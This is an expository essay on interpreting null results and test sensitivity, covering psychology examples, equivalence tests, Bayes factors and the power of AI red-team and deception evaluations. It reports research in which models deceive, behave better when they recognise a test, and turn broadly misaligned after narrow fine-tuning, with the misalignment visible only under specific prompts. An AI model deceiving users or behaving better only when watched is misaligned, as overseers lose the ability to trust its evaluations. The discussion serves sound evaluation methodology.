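Psychologists who study schizophrenia have long faced this problem. People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than other people on almost every kind of task, so a low score on one task reveals little about what is specifically wrong. Researchers therefore look for a differential deficit, a larger deficit on some tasks than on others.

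In 1973, Chapman and Chapman argued that artefacts clouded the findings of most such studies. If two tests differ in reliability, the more reliable one will show the larger deficit in less able people, even if their underlying deficit is general. Noise increases the spread of the scores, so an effect looks smaller when researchers express it in standard deviations. Because reliability is a share of variance, the effect shrinks by its square root:

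observed effect = true effect × √reliability

Suppose patients are 0.5 standard deviations below healthy people on each of two abilities. The test of one ability has a reliability of 0.8, and the test of the other 0.2.

| Reliability | Observed effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 79 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 314 |

A study with 79 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the deficit on the first test but only about a 29% chance on the second. More than half of such studies would find a significant deficit on the first test alone, even though the two deficits are equal.

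A large enough sample would reveal both deficits, but it would not remove the artefact. With 2,000 people in each group, an interaction test would correctly show a highly significant difference between the observed effects of 0.45 and 0.22, and a researcher could still wrongly conclude that the patients had a larger deficit in the first ability. Strauss (2001), in *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits*, notes that such an interaction is ambiguous unless the tests have comparable discriminating power, meaning that they are about equally good at separating people who really differ.

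Expressing the effects in raw points avoids only part of the problem. Random noise makes the average gap in points harder to detect but doesn't shrink it. However, the same difference in ability can produce a larger gap in points on one test than on another. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), Chapman and Chapman recalled that people with a general deficit differ most from others on tests with high reliability and high variance. These tests tend to have items of medium difficulty, since nearly everyone gets the same result on very easy or very hard items.

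They added that the artefact matters just as much in studies of children, people with brain damage and other low-scoring groups. In *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, Baron and Treiman (1980) gave a similar warning about comparing groups on an experimental task and a control task.

In an AI evaluation, an inaccurate grader can have a similar effect, and it does shrink changes in points. Suppose the developer's grader catches 60% of false reports and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If p is the true rate of false reports, the deception score will on average be:

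0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5p

At the baseline true rate of 20%, the score is also 20%, so the grader looks accurate, but only because its false positives and false negatives cancel out. If fine-tuning halves the true rate to 10%, the score falls only to 15%, because it changes by half as much as the true rate does.

Suppose the refusal grader catches 95% of refusals and wrongly counts 5% of other answers as refusals. A true 10-point improvement in refusals would then appear as 9 points. If fine-tuning improved both behaviours by 10 points, the developer would detect the improvement in refusals about 85% of the time with these samples, and the improvement in honesty only about a quarter of the time.

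### Contextual cuing

Research on unconscious learning shows how weak tests can mislead a whole field. In a contextual cuing experiment, people search for a letter T among several letter Ls. Some arrangements repeat, and people gradually become faster at finding the T in these than in new ones. Afterwards, they try to tell the repeated arrangements from new ones, or guess where the T would be in an arrangement that no longer contains it. If they do no better than chance, researchers usually conclude that the learning was unconscious. This result is a single dissociation because repetition speeds up the search but has no detected effect on awareness.

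*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 studies containing 181 statistical analyses of awareness. Of these, 78.5% found no significant awareness. This is weaker support for unconscious learning than it looks, because if people had really been unaware, at most about 5% of the analyses should have been significant, and 21.5% were. Most of the non-significant results were also in the same direction as the significant ones, and overall, people scored above chance in about two-thirds of the experiments.

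The researchers could calculate an effect size for 96 of the analyses. The pooled effect was 0.31 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.37. It was still 0.16 after they removed every analysis that was significant by itself. The true average may be below 0.31, because many studies with non-significant results didn't report enough information to include.

The median sample was 16 people. For an effect of 0.31, this gives a power of about 21%, almost exactly the share of analyses that were significant. A study would need 84 people to have 80% power. We would therefore expect the usual pattern of results if people were slightly aware and most studies were too small to detect that awareness.

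The two tests were also very unequal in length. Researchers typically measured search times over more than 500 trials, but the awareness test rarely had more than 24 or 40. Vadillo and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which awareness was not significant over 24 trials but became significant over 96.

### Arguments for unconscious learning

Vadillo and colleagues found that awareness tests with more trials were more likely to give a significant result, with a weaker trend in the same direction for studies with more people. This is the opposite of what we would expect if journals' preference for significant results had inflated the 21.5%, because that preference should make significant results more common in small, imprecise studies.

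A short test can make real knowledge look slight. Awareness could therefore explain the learning even when its measured effect is smaller than the effect on search times, which is usually larger than one standard deviation. Vadillo and colleagues simulated people who recognised two of the 12 repeated arrangements and guessed on everything else. The awareness effect was only 0.44 standard deviations, before adding any further measurement error.

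Some researchers have instead looked only at people who score at or below chance on the awareness test. These people still find the T faster in repeated arrangements, which seems to show that they learned unconsciously. Vadillo and colleagues tested this reasoning with a simulation in which both scores depended only on the strength of a person's memory, plus noise. The average person was 100 milliseconds faster on repeated arrangements, and those who scored at or below chance on awareness were still about 70 milliseconds faster. This happened because of regression to the mean. Many of them had some memory of the arrangements but scored badly on awareness through bad luck, which did not carry over to their search times.

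A better argument for separate mechanisms is that people who learn more do not seem to be more aware. Most early studies were far too small to show this. In one, the correlation was 0.42 and not significant, but its 95% interval ran from −0.14 to 0.77. Colagiuri and Livesey later ran much larger experiments, one with 766 people, and still found almost no correlation. Four further experiments, each with more than 100 people, also found no significant correlation, although people scored above chance on awareness in all four.

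Low reliability could hide a correlation even in a large sample, because the highest correlation two tests can be expected to show is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In one of the four experiments, the reliabilities were 0.48 for learning and 0.34 for awareness, so even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of only about 0.4.

This doesn't fully answer the argument, however. When researchers pooled these seven experiments, with 1,383 people, the observed correlation between the two scores was 0.04, rising to 0.10 (interval −0.02 to 0.23) after correction for unreliability. If the correction is roughly right, the data are compatible with a weak relationship or none, but not with a single memory that determines both scores apart from noise. Large samples have therefore weakened the claim that people are unaware of what they learn, but they have also made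 the simplest one-variable explanation less plausible.

Defenders can also question whether the tests measure awareness at all. Someone might pick out a repeated arrangement because it feels right, without consciously remembering it. On that view, scoring above chance doesn't prove that the learning was conscious. But a researcher who argues this can't treat a chance score on the same test as good evidence that the learning was unconscious.

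A more direct approach is to manipulate awareness and see whether learning changes. Chun and Jiang told people that some arrangements would repeat and that remembering them would help. This did not significantly improve their learning, but they also scored no better than chance on the awareness test, so the instruction may not have made them more aware of the repeats. In a later experiment by Kroell and colleagues, people memorised some of the arrangements beforehand, and these sped up their search substantially more than other repeated arrangements did. Conscious knowledge can therefore contribute to the effect, but this doesn't show that it is necessary.

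The problem in contextual cuing also affects research on probabilistic cuing, in which people learn where a target is likely to appear. *Unconscious or underpowered?* reports that past studies individually had too little power to detect awareness, but showed signs of it when the researchers pooled them. Two new studies with more sensitive awareness measures also found evidence of awareness. More generally, *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* argues that one performance score and one awareness score per person are usually not enough to tell one underlying process from two.

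### Making two tests comparable

Chapman and Chapman's main remedy was to match the tests before comparing the groups. The tests should match in reliability, the shape of the score distribution, and the average, spread and distribution of item difficulty. Researchers should do this matching using only healthy people, because if they included the patients, they might select items that hid the deficit they wanted to study.

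When researchers can't match the tests, they can at least report how well each one discriminates and work out which way the artefact would push the results. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction* does this for two tests of mental control in people with schizophrenia. The patients had a specific deficit on one test and did relatively well on the other, the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. On the trials that mattered most, true-score variance, the part of the variance that reflects real differences between people, was more than five times as large for the Stroop task. Unequal discriminating power should therefore have made the Stroop deficit look larger, so it is unlikely to explain why the patients had more trouble with the other test.

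Researchers also need to measure a test's reliability in the population they are studying. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* describes a test that correlated more strongly with a second test in people with schizophrenia than in healthy people. The first test was also less reliable in the healthy group, which could have produced the difference by itself. Similarly, a deception test might reliably rank ten models from different developers, because those models differ so much, but not ten versions of one model saved during training.

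The developer could match the refusal and deception tests on a set of reference models that excludes the fine-tuned one. These models should be similar enough to the original model for the reliability figures to be relevant. The developer would choose requests and scenarios so that the two tests have similar average scores, spread and reliability across the reference models. It could then put the two changes in a common unit by expressing each relative to the real differences among those models, although a different set of reference models might give a somewhat different answer. The developer would then test the difference between the two changes and report its confidence interval, whether or not either change was significant by itself.

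## How strongly a null result counts against an effect

If researchers know how sensitive a test is, they can calculate how strongly a null result counts against an effect.

### Absence of evidence

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it had only 100, which gave it a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

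Mistakes like this can delay good treatments. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five found a significant benefit, but the pooled trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant trials for a long delay before doctors appreciated the value of streptokinase, the main drug in these trials.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true. He suggested a more charitable reading, that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence. His argument uses the law of likelihood, which holds that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. If a test would probably have detected an effect, a null result is more probable without the effect than with it, so it favours the hypothesis of no effect.

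### The likelihood ratio of a null result

Let s be the test's sensitivity to an effect of a stated size, and let f be its false-alarm rate, the chance that it registers an effect when there is none. If the effect exists, the chance of a null result is 1 − s. If it doesn't, the chance is 1 − f. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the effect exists change by the ratio of these two chances, which is called the likelihood ratio:

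odds after a null result = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

A positive result multiplies the odds by s / f instead. With the conventional false-alarm rate of 0.05, the factors are:

| Sensitivity | Factor after a null result | Probability of the effect, if it was 50% before | Factor after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 46% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 34% | 10 |
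| 0.8 | 0.21 | 17% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 10% | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% | 20 |

The slogan holds for the trial with 100 patients, which belongs in the first row. Its power was the same as its false-alarm rate, so its nonsignificant result was no evidence against a worthwhile difference.

When a test has low sensitivity, a positive result is much stronger evidence for an effect than a null result is against one. At a sensitivity of 0.2, a positive result multiplies the odds of an effect by four, but a null result barely changes them. Increasing sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.99 hardly affects the strength of a positive result, but it makes a null result ten times as strong.

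The same null result can be strong evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a small one. The developer in the earlier sections had about a 25% chance of detecting a fall in deception from 20% to 15%, and about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%. Given only that the result was not significant, the factors are therefore 0.79 for the smaller fall and 0.21 for the larger one. The developer also estimated a fall of one point, with a standard error of about four. Using that estimate, the factors are about 0.63 and 0.08, so the developer has fairly good evidence against a halving of deception and little evidence against a five-point fall.

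All of this assumes that the test can register the effect. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the grader can't recognise the relevant kind of deception at all. The factor for a halving of deception, based on non-significance alone, then rises from 0.21 to 0.45. It could not fall below 0.30 even with unlimited scenarios. Beyond some point, the developer would therefore learn more by checking the grader than by adding scenarios.

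The 30% in this example is a guess. A null result can still reasonably change someone's mind when nobody has measured the test's sensitivity, but another person with a different guess could reasonably disagree about how much. One response to Sober defends the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" on related grounds, interpreting it to mean that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence, which would require likelihoods with an objective basis.

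### The smallest effect a comparison would detect

For a difference between two conditions, researchers can calculate the minimum detectable effect from the standard error:

1. The result is significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
2. Estimates vary around the true effect, and 80% of them are higher than a point 0.84 standard errors below it.
3. The study therefore has 80% power when the true effect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

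If the deception rate fell to 10%, the developer's standard error would be about 3.6 points, which gives the minimum detectable effect of ten points mentioned in the first section.

A study still has about a 29% chance of detecting an effect half as large as this figure, so the figure doesn't separate effects a study can detect from those it can't. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) similarly point out in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* that a study may miss effects below the minimum, but that this doesn't mean they are zero.

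#### Paired questions

The developer drew new scenarios for each test. If it had used the same 200 scenarios before and after fine-tuning, it could have compared the two versions of the model scenario by scenario. Some scenarios tempt both versions to lie, and a paired comparison removes the noise that comes from drawing more of these scenarios in one test than in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this method for language models and gave the standard error of a paired difference:

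√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

If the correlation r between the two sets of scores were 0.5, the developer's standard error would fall from 4 points to 2.8, the same improvement as doubling the number of scenarios.

When each answer is scored right or wrong, the noise in a comparison of two models depends on how often they disagree. Zhuang and colleagues calculate that if the models disagree on 10% of questions, the minimum detectable effect is about four points with 500 questions and about nine points with 100.

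Miller also calculated that a paired comparison needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, and he suggested that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The figure should be about 727, because the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes gives a variance of 1/12 for the difference, not 1/9. Both figures apply only if researchers can read off each model's exact probability of answering correctly. If each model instead gives one sampled answer per question, as in many evaluations, Miller's formula and his assumptions about question difficulty give about 3,600 questions. Sampling several answers to each question would reduce that number.

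#### Clustered questions

Many evaluations contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Clustered standard errors account for this. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the ratio was 1.9.

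Ignoring clusters is usually described as a cause of false positives, but it also makes null results look stronger than they are. If the standard error is too small, the confidence interval is too narrow, and the study seems to rule out effects it could easily have missed.

Later studies suggest that the problem is widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines give standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A study reported as able to detect a four-point effect could then detect only effects of about seven to ten points or more. The same paper uses several paraphrases of each question and accounts for clustering by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

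#### Corrections for many comparisons

Researchers who make many comparisons often use a stricter significance threshold to limit false positives, but this also reduces sensitivity. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. Calculated from the published scores, each of these gaps would have been significant without the correction, so it would be a mistake to read the corrected results as evidence that the models are equally good. Chandrahas also lacked the question-by-question results needed for a paired test, which might have separated more of the models.

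#### Power calculated from the observed effect

Some researchers calculate power after a null result by assuming that the true effect equals the observed effect. This adds no information, because the calculated power depends only on the p-value. If the observed effect is z standard errors from zero, the calculated power is approximately the chance that a new estimate, also measured in standard errors and centred on z, exceeds 1.96. When p is 0.05, z is 1.96 and the power is 50%. A larger p-value always gives lower power.

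Calculating power from the observed effect makes every non-significant result seem to come from a study with low power, even if the study was very large and measured a negligible effect precisely. The calculation can also rank studies in the wrong order. Suppose two studies both have a standard error of four points, but the first observes an effect of one point and the second an effect of six. Their calculated power is about 6% and 32%, respectively, although they were equally sensitive and the first has better evidence against a large positive effect. A power calculation is useful only if the researchers chose its effect size for reasons other than the result.

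### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that any difference is small. The researcher chooses a margin, such as ±3 points, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference lies outside it. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, and the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors inside both ends.

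Suppose the estimated difference is 0.5 and its standard error is 1:

| Margin | Distance from lower end | Distance from upper end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 3.5 standard errors | 2.5 standard errors | Equivalent |
| ±2 | 2.5 standard errors | 1.5 standard errors | Not shown to be equivalent |

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin gives the same answer more quickly. Here the interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1. It is a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because each of the two tests is one-sided, with a 5% error rate.

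With a margin of ±2, the study is inconclusive because it neither passes the equivalence test nor finds a significant difference from zero. Failing the equivalence test doesn't show that the difference is larger than 2. A larger study might find a difference that is both statistically significant and small enough to pass the equivalence test.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If fine-tuning had no effect on deception, the developer would need about 1,100 scenarios before fine-tuning and 1,100 after to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points. For a margin of two points, it would need about 6,900 each time. Pairing the results by scenario would reduce these numbers, and so would using a single one-sided test if the developer only wanted to rule out an increase in deception.

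### Who should set the margin

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, so researchers who set the margin after seeing the data can always get the result they want. In the example above, they could conclude equivalence with any margin above 2.15.

Fixing the margin in advance prevents this, but someone still has to decide what is too small to matter. In Patra and Jha's example, a school district testing a reading app decides before the study that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost of licences and teachers' time. The district is well placed to set this margin because it pays those costs and has no reason to prefer either answer.

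An AI developer, by contrast, usually wants to show that a change did no harm. A wide margin makes this easier, but the people exposed to the harm would prefer a narrow one. If a model reports on a million failed tasks a day, even a one-percentage-point increase in its rate of deception means 10,000 more false reports a day. A regulator or an outside evaluator could set the margin based on consequences like these. It would also have to consider the cost of testing, because every change would fail if no affordable study could meet the margin.

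In medicine, Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticised a trial's conclusion that removing children's adenoids was ineffective against ear infections. The confidence interval included an absolute reduction in risk of 18%. The researchers had been looking for a reduction of 25%, but a parent might well consider 18% worthwhile.

A margin that suits one update may also be too generous for a series of them. If a developer accepts ten updates in a row, and each could increase deception by up to two points, the total increase could be 20 points. Comparing each new version with the original version as well as its predecessor would avoid this.

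### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. When each hypothesis specifies a single effect size, the Bayes factor is just a likelihood ratio. More often, one hypothesis is that the effect is exactly zero, and the other is that it could have a range of sizes, some more probable than others. The researcher has to specify this range.

Suppose that under the second hypothesis the effect follows a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. For an estimate d with standard error SE, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is:

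√(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp[−(d² / 2SE²) × τ² / (τ² + SE²)]

For the same estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 1, this gives:

| Typical size of effect expected, τ | Bayes factor in favour of zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 8.9 |

The evidence for zero seems stronger when the alternative includes very large effects, because the data clearly don't support those. A researcher who wants to support a null result could therefore exaggerate the evidence by choosing an unrealistically large τ. Researchers can guard against this much as they would against an overly wide margin, which is the same kind of problem, by fixing τ in advance, justifying it, and reporting the results for other reasonable values.

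An advantage of Bayes factors is that they distinguish a lack of evidence, when the factor is close to 1, from evidence that an effect is zero. But as Patra and Jha point out, evidence that an effect is exactly zero and evidence that it is negligible support different claims. Suppose a much larger study also estimates a difference of 0.5, but with a standard error of 0.1. The difference is clearly equivalent to zero within ±2, yet with τ = 3 the Bayes factor is nearly 9,000 to 1 against zero.

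For most decisions about AI models, an equivalence test is more useful than a test of whether the effect is exactly zero. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it would be surprising if it had exactly no effect on any behaviour, and the developer mainly needs to know whether the effect is large enough to matter. A Bayesian can test this too, by comparing the hypothesis that the effect is inside the equivalence margin with the hypothesis that it is outside.

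### Behaviours that never appear

When a behaviour never appears in a test, the usual standard error is zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. Researchers can instead calculate the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with seeing no cases.

If a model produces a harmful output with probability p on each of n independent prompts, the chance of no harmful outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

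(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medical researchers in 1983. With 100 clean results the upper bound is about 3%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.3%.

The rule bounds the rate of harmful outputs that the grader detects. If the grader catches only 60% of harmful outputs, the bound on the true rate is about 1.7 times as high (1/0.6).

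### What 520 clean results can show

Bandana Kaur applies this reasoning to safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint. One of her main examples is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful outputs on all 520, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%.

Kaur then asks how well the same result distinguishes an elevated harm rate of 0.1% from an acceptable rate of 0.05%. The chance of a clean result is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher rate a probability of about 44%.

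There is no contradiction between the bound and the likelihood ratio. The test gives good evidence against rates above 0.57%, but both of Kaur's rates are far below that. In each row below, the acceptable rate is half the elevated one:

| Elevated rate | Chance of 520 clean results at that rate | Likelihood ratio | Clean results needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
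| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

The likelihood ratio depends on Kaur's decision to compare each rate with half that rate. If the acceptable rate were zero, the ratio in the second row would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. That would only halve the number of prompts needed, so she is still right that a few hundred prompts can be enough for common harms but rare harms need far more.

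The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who thinks the elevated and acceptable rates are equally likely, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should require a likelihood ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean results if the elevated rate is 1%, but about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

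Kaur says that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. As she acknowledges later in the paper, a single harmful output is also evidence for the safer rate of 0.5%, so her claim doesn't mean that a clean result would outweigh evidence of danger. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs on 520 prompts, and a model with a 0.5% rate would produce between two and three. A single harmful output counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%.

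#### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur calculated the power of eight published test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. None had 80% power, which would require about 3,700 prompts per model even with a one-sided test. The power was 23% for AdvBench and 19% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. The largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, had 59%. When the starting rate was 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

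The suites were better at the simpler task of ruling out a high harm rate in one model. Seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a true harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of producing a clean result. None has the about 2,995 prompts needed to reach the same threshold for a rate of 0.1%.

Kaur's audit assesses the suites' sizes, not their quality. She assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to every suite. She notes that some suites don't measure harmful outputs. XSTest, for example, uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and another suite consists of multiple-choice questions. The figures therefore show the power a test of each size would have if it measured harm directly.

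#### Related prompts

The calculations also assume that prompts are independent, although many test suites contain groups of prompts written from the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

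When a test finds no harmful outputs, every result is the same, so the data contain no information about the correlation within groups. The researcher has to estimate that correlation from another model that did produce some harmful outputs, or assume a cautious value.

Researchers also have to say what they are counting. Kaur discusses a 2023 report in which Anthropic found four harmful cases out of 328 prompts for its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only how many prompts had a harmful response. Readers can't calculate from those figures the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

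#### Skilled attacks and positive controls

A few skilled attempts that fail can be stronger evidence against an effect than thousands of clean results from fixed prompts. Suppose a red team's whole campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Kaur calculates that matching this would take about 4,400 clean results from a fixed set of prompts when the elevated rate is 0.1%.

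If the campaign would also succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, and one failure is much weaker evidence that the model is not dangerous. The campaign therefore needs a high success rate against dangerous models and a lower one against acceptable models.

These percentages are hypothetical. To measure the first, a red team needs a positive control, here a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur argues that a null result can't be weighed without one. The second is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable. The red team should also count whole campaigns, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the model's last reply, has made one attempt, not 100.

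#### From the test to real use

Even a very low upper bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The tests therefore don't represent ordinary use but, as Kaur says, the comparison doesn't show how well they represent deliberate attacks, which may matter more for the worst harms.

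Evaluation awareness can also mislead a researcher who uses a positive control. If the tested model recognises the test and behaves better, but the control doesn't recognise it, the test will look more sensitive than it is.

### Reporting bounds instead of "no effect"

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, October 2026) shows how researchers can report null results more informatively. Many developers use a language model as a judge to score other work and sometimes replace it with a newer version. Zhang and Yang gave research proposals to old and new versions of three judges and investigated why the scores changed.

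For their null results, they reported the smallest margin that would have passed an equivalence test, along with the minimum detectable effect. Three of the results were, in standard deviations:

| Question | Proposals | Estimate | 95% interval | Smallest passing margin | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does giving both versions the same facts bring their scores closer? | 128 | 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.16 | ±0.14 | 0.14 |
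| Does a judge's feedback improve proposals more than general revision? | 20 | 0.06 | −0.17 to 0.30 | ±0.26 | 0.34 |
| Does a list of a proposal's flaws bring the versions' scores closer than an irrelevant list? (one judge) | 33 | −0.08 | −0.49 to 0.33 | ±0.43 | 0.59 |

The first two estimates are the same, and "no significant effect" would describe both. But the first result rules out effects of about 0.14 or more, while the second leaves open effects almost twice as large.

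Zhang and Yang avoid calling these results equivalent to zero because they calculated the margins from the data instead of fixing them in advance. Readers with their own standard can still use the margins. For example, someone who had decided beforehand that effects below 0.2 don't matter could accept the first result as negligible, but not the second.

The third result shows why the bounds matter. It comes from an attempt to replicate an earlier finding, from the other two judges, that lists of flaws brought the versions' scores closer by 0.21. In the main text, Zhang and Yang call the replication a null result and conclude that the effect is specific to certain judges at best, but in an appendix they say that a bound as wide as ±0.43 should be read as inconclusive.

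The appendix is right. With a minimum detectable effect of 0.59, the replication had only about a 27% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, even with the one-sided test it used. The lack of significance therefore multiplies the odds of such an effect by about 0.77. Using the estimate itself, which was slightly negative, gives a factor of about 0.4. The replication is some evidence against the earlier finding, but even with the lower factor, an effect that seemed 80% likely beforehand would still be about 60% likely afterwards.

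## Experiments that change a model's prompts, training or precision

### Emergent misalignment

The developer's hypothetical double dissociation has a close counterpart in research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code and no warning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

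Fine-tuning on insecure code may simply have weakened the model's safety training. Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. If that were the whole explanation, a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests should misbehave in the same way. Betley and colleagues compared the two and found that the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers to open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, while the models fine-tuned to comply accepted more harmful requests.

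This is a cross-over between two fine-tuned models, so it rules out any single variable, such as weakened safety training, that raises both scores.

A single variable could still have opposite effects on the two scores, as with guardedness in the developer's example. It might be how far the model serves the user. Training on harmful requests could increase it, and training on code that secretly harms the user could reduce it. The original model would fall in between, with both scores near the floor. If so, insecure-code models should never accept more harmful requests than the original model. A small rise in acceptance would count against this explanation, but researchers would first have to show that fine-tuning on secure code doesn't produce the same rise.

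*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds evidence from a version of GPT-4o that was rewarded for answering every query and never trained to refuse harmful ones. The model scored 7% on a misalignment test because of a few narrow behaviours, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly misaligned. When researchers fine-tuned it on incorrect answers, it became about as misaligned as safety-trained models did after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model broadly misaligned even if it has no habit of refusing, and losing that habit isn't enough to cause broad misalignment.

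These results are good evidence that emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusals, but they don't show that the model has separate components for refusal and for good conduct in general. Domingues and colleagues list several competing explanations of emergent misalignment, including a "misaligned persona" that fine-tuning strengthens and the intentions that the training data imply. Either could produce this pattern even if the two behaviours share most of their underlying mechanisms.

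### Control models that seemed unaffected

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned to give secure code in response to the same requests. The other learned to give the same insecure code, but to users who explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Because the insecure code was the same, the second null result suggested that broad misalignment depends on the apparent intention behind the code rather than on the code itself.

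Dubiński and colleagues repeated this experiment with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. They trained seven copies of each control and sampled 100 answers from each copy to each of eight questions, for a total of 5,600 answers per control. If the answers were independent and none was misaligned, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the misalignment rate at about 0.05%. Both controls had rates near zero on the standard questions.

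The researchers then reworded the questions to resemble the educational training data, for example by adding that the request was for legitimate purposes. The rate for the educational models rose to 7.1%, while the rate for the secure-code models stayed near zero. Sampling more answers to the standard questions would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4o's rate on the reworded questions was much lower, at 0.3%.

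The same weakness affects tests of possible remedies. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with examples of good behaviour, models whose training data were 90% insecure code still looked almost normal on the standard questions. A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) asking for answers in the form of a Python string changed this:

| Model trained on 90% insecure code | Standard questions | With the coding prompt |
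|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A null result can also depend on the choice of model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families of open models, training on insecure code produces emergent misalignment only in the versions specialised for programming. A researcher who tested only the general versions would therefore find no emergent misalignment.

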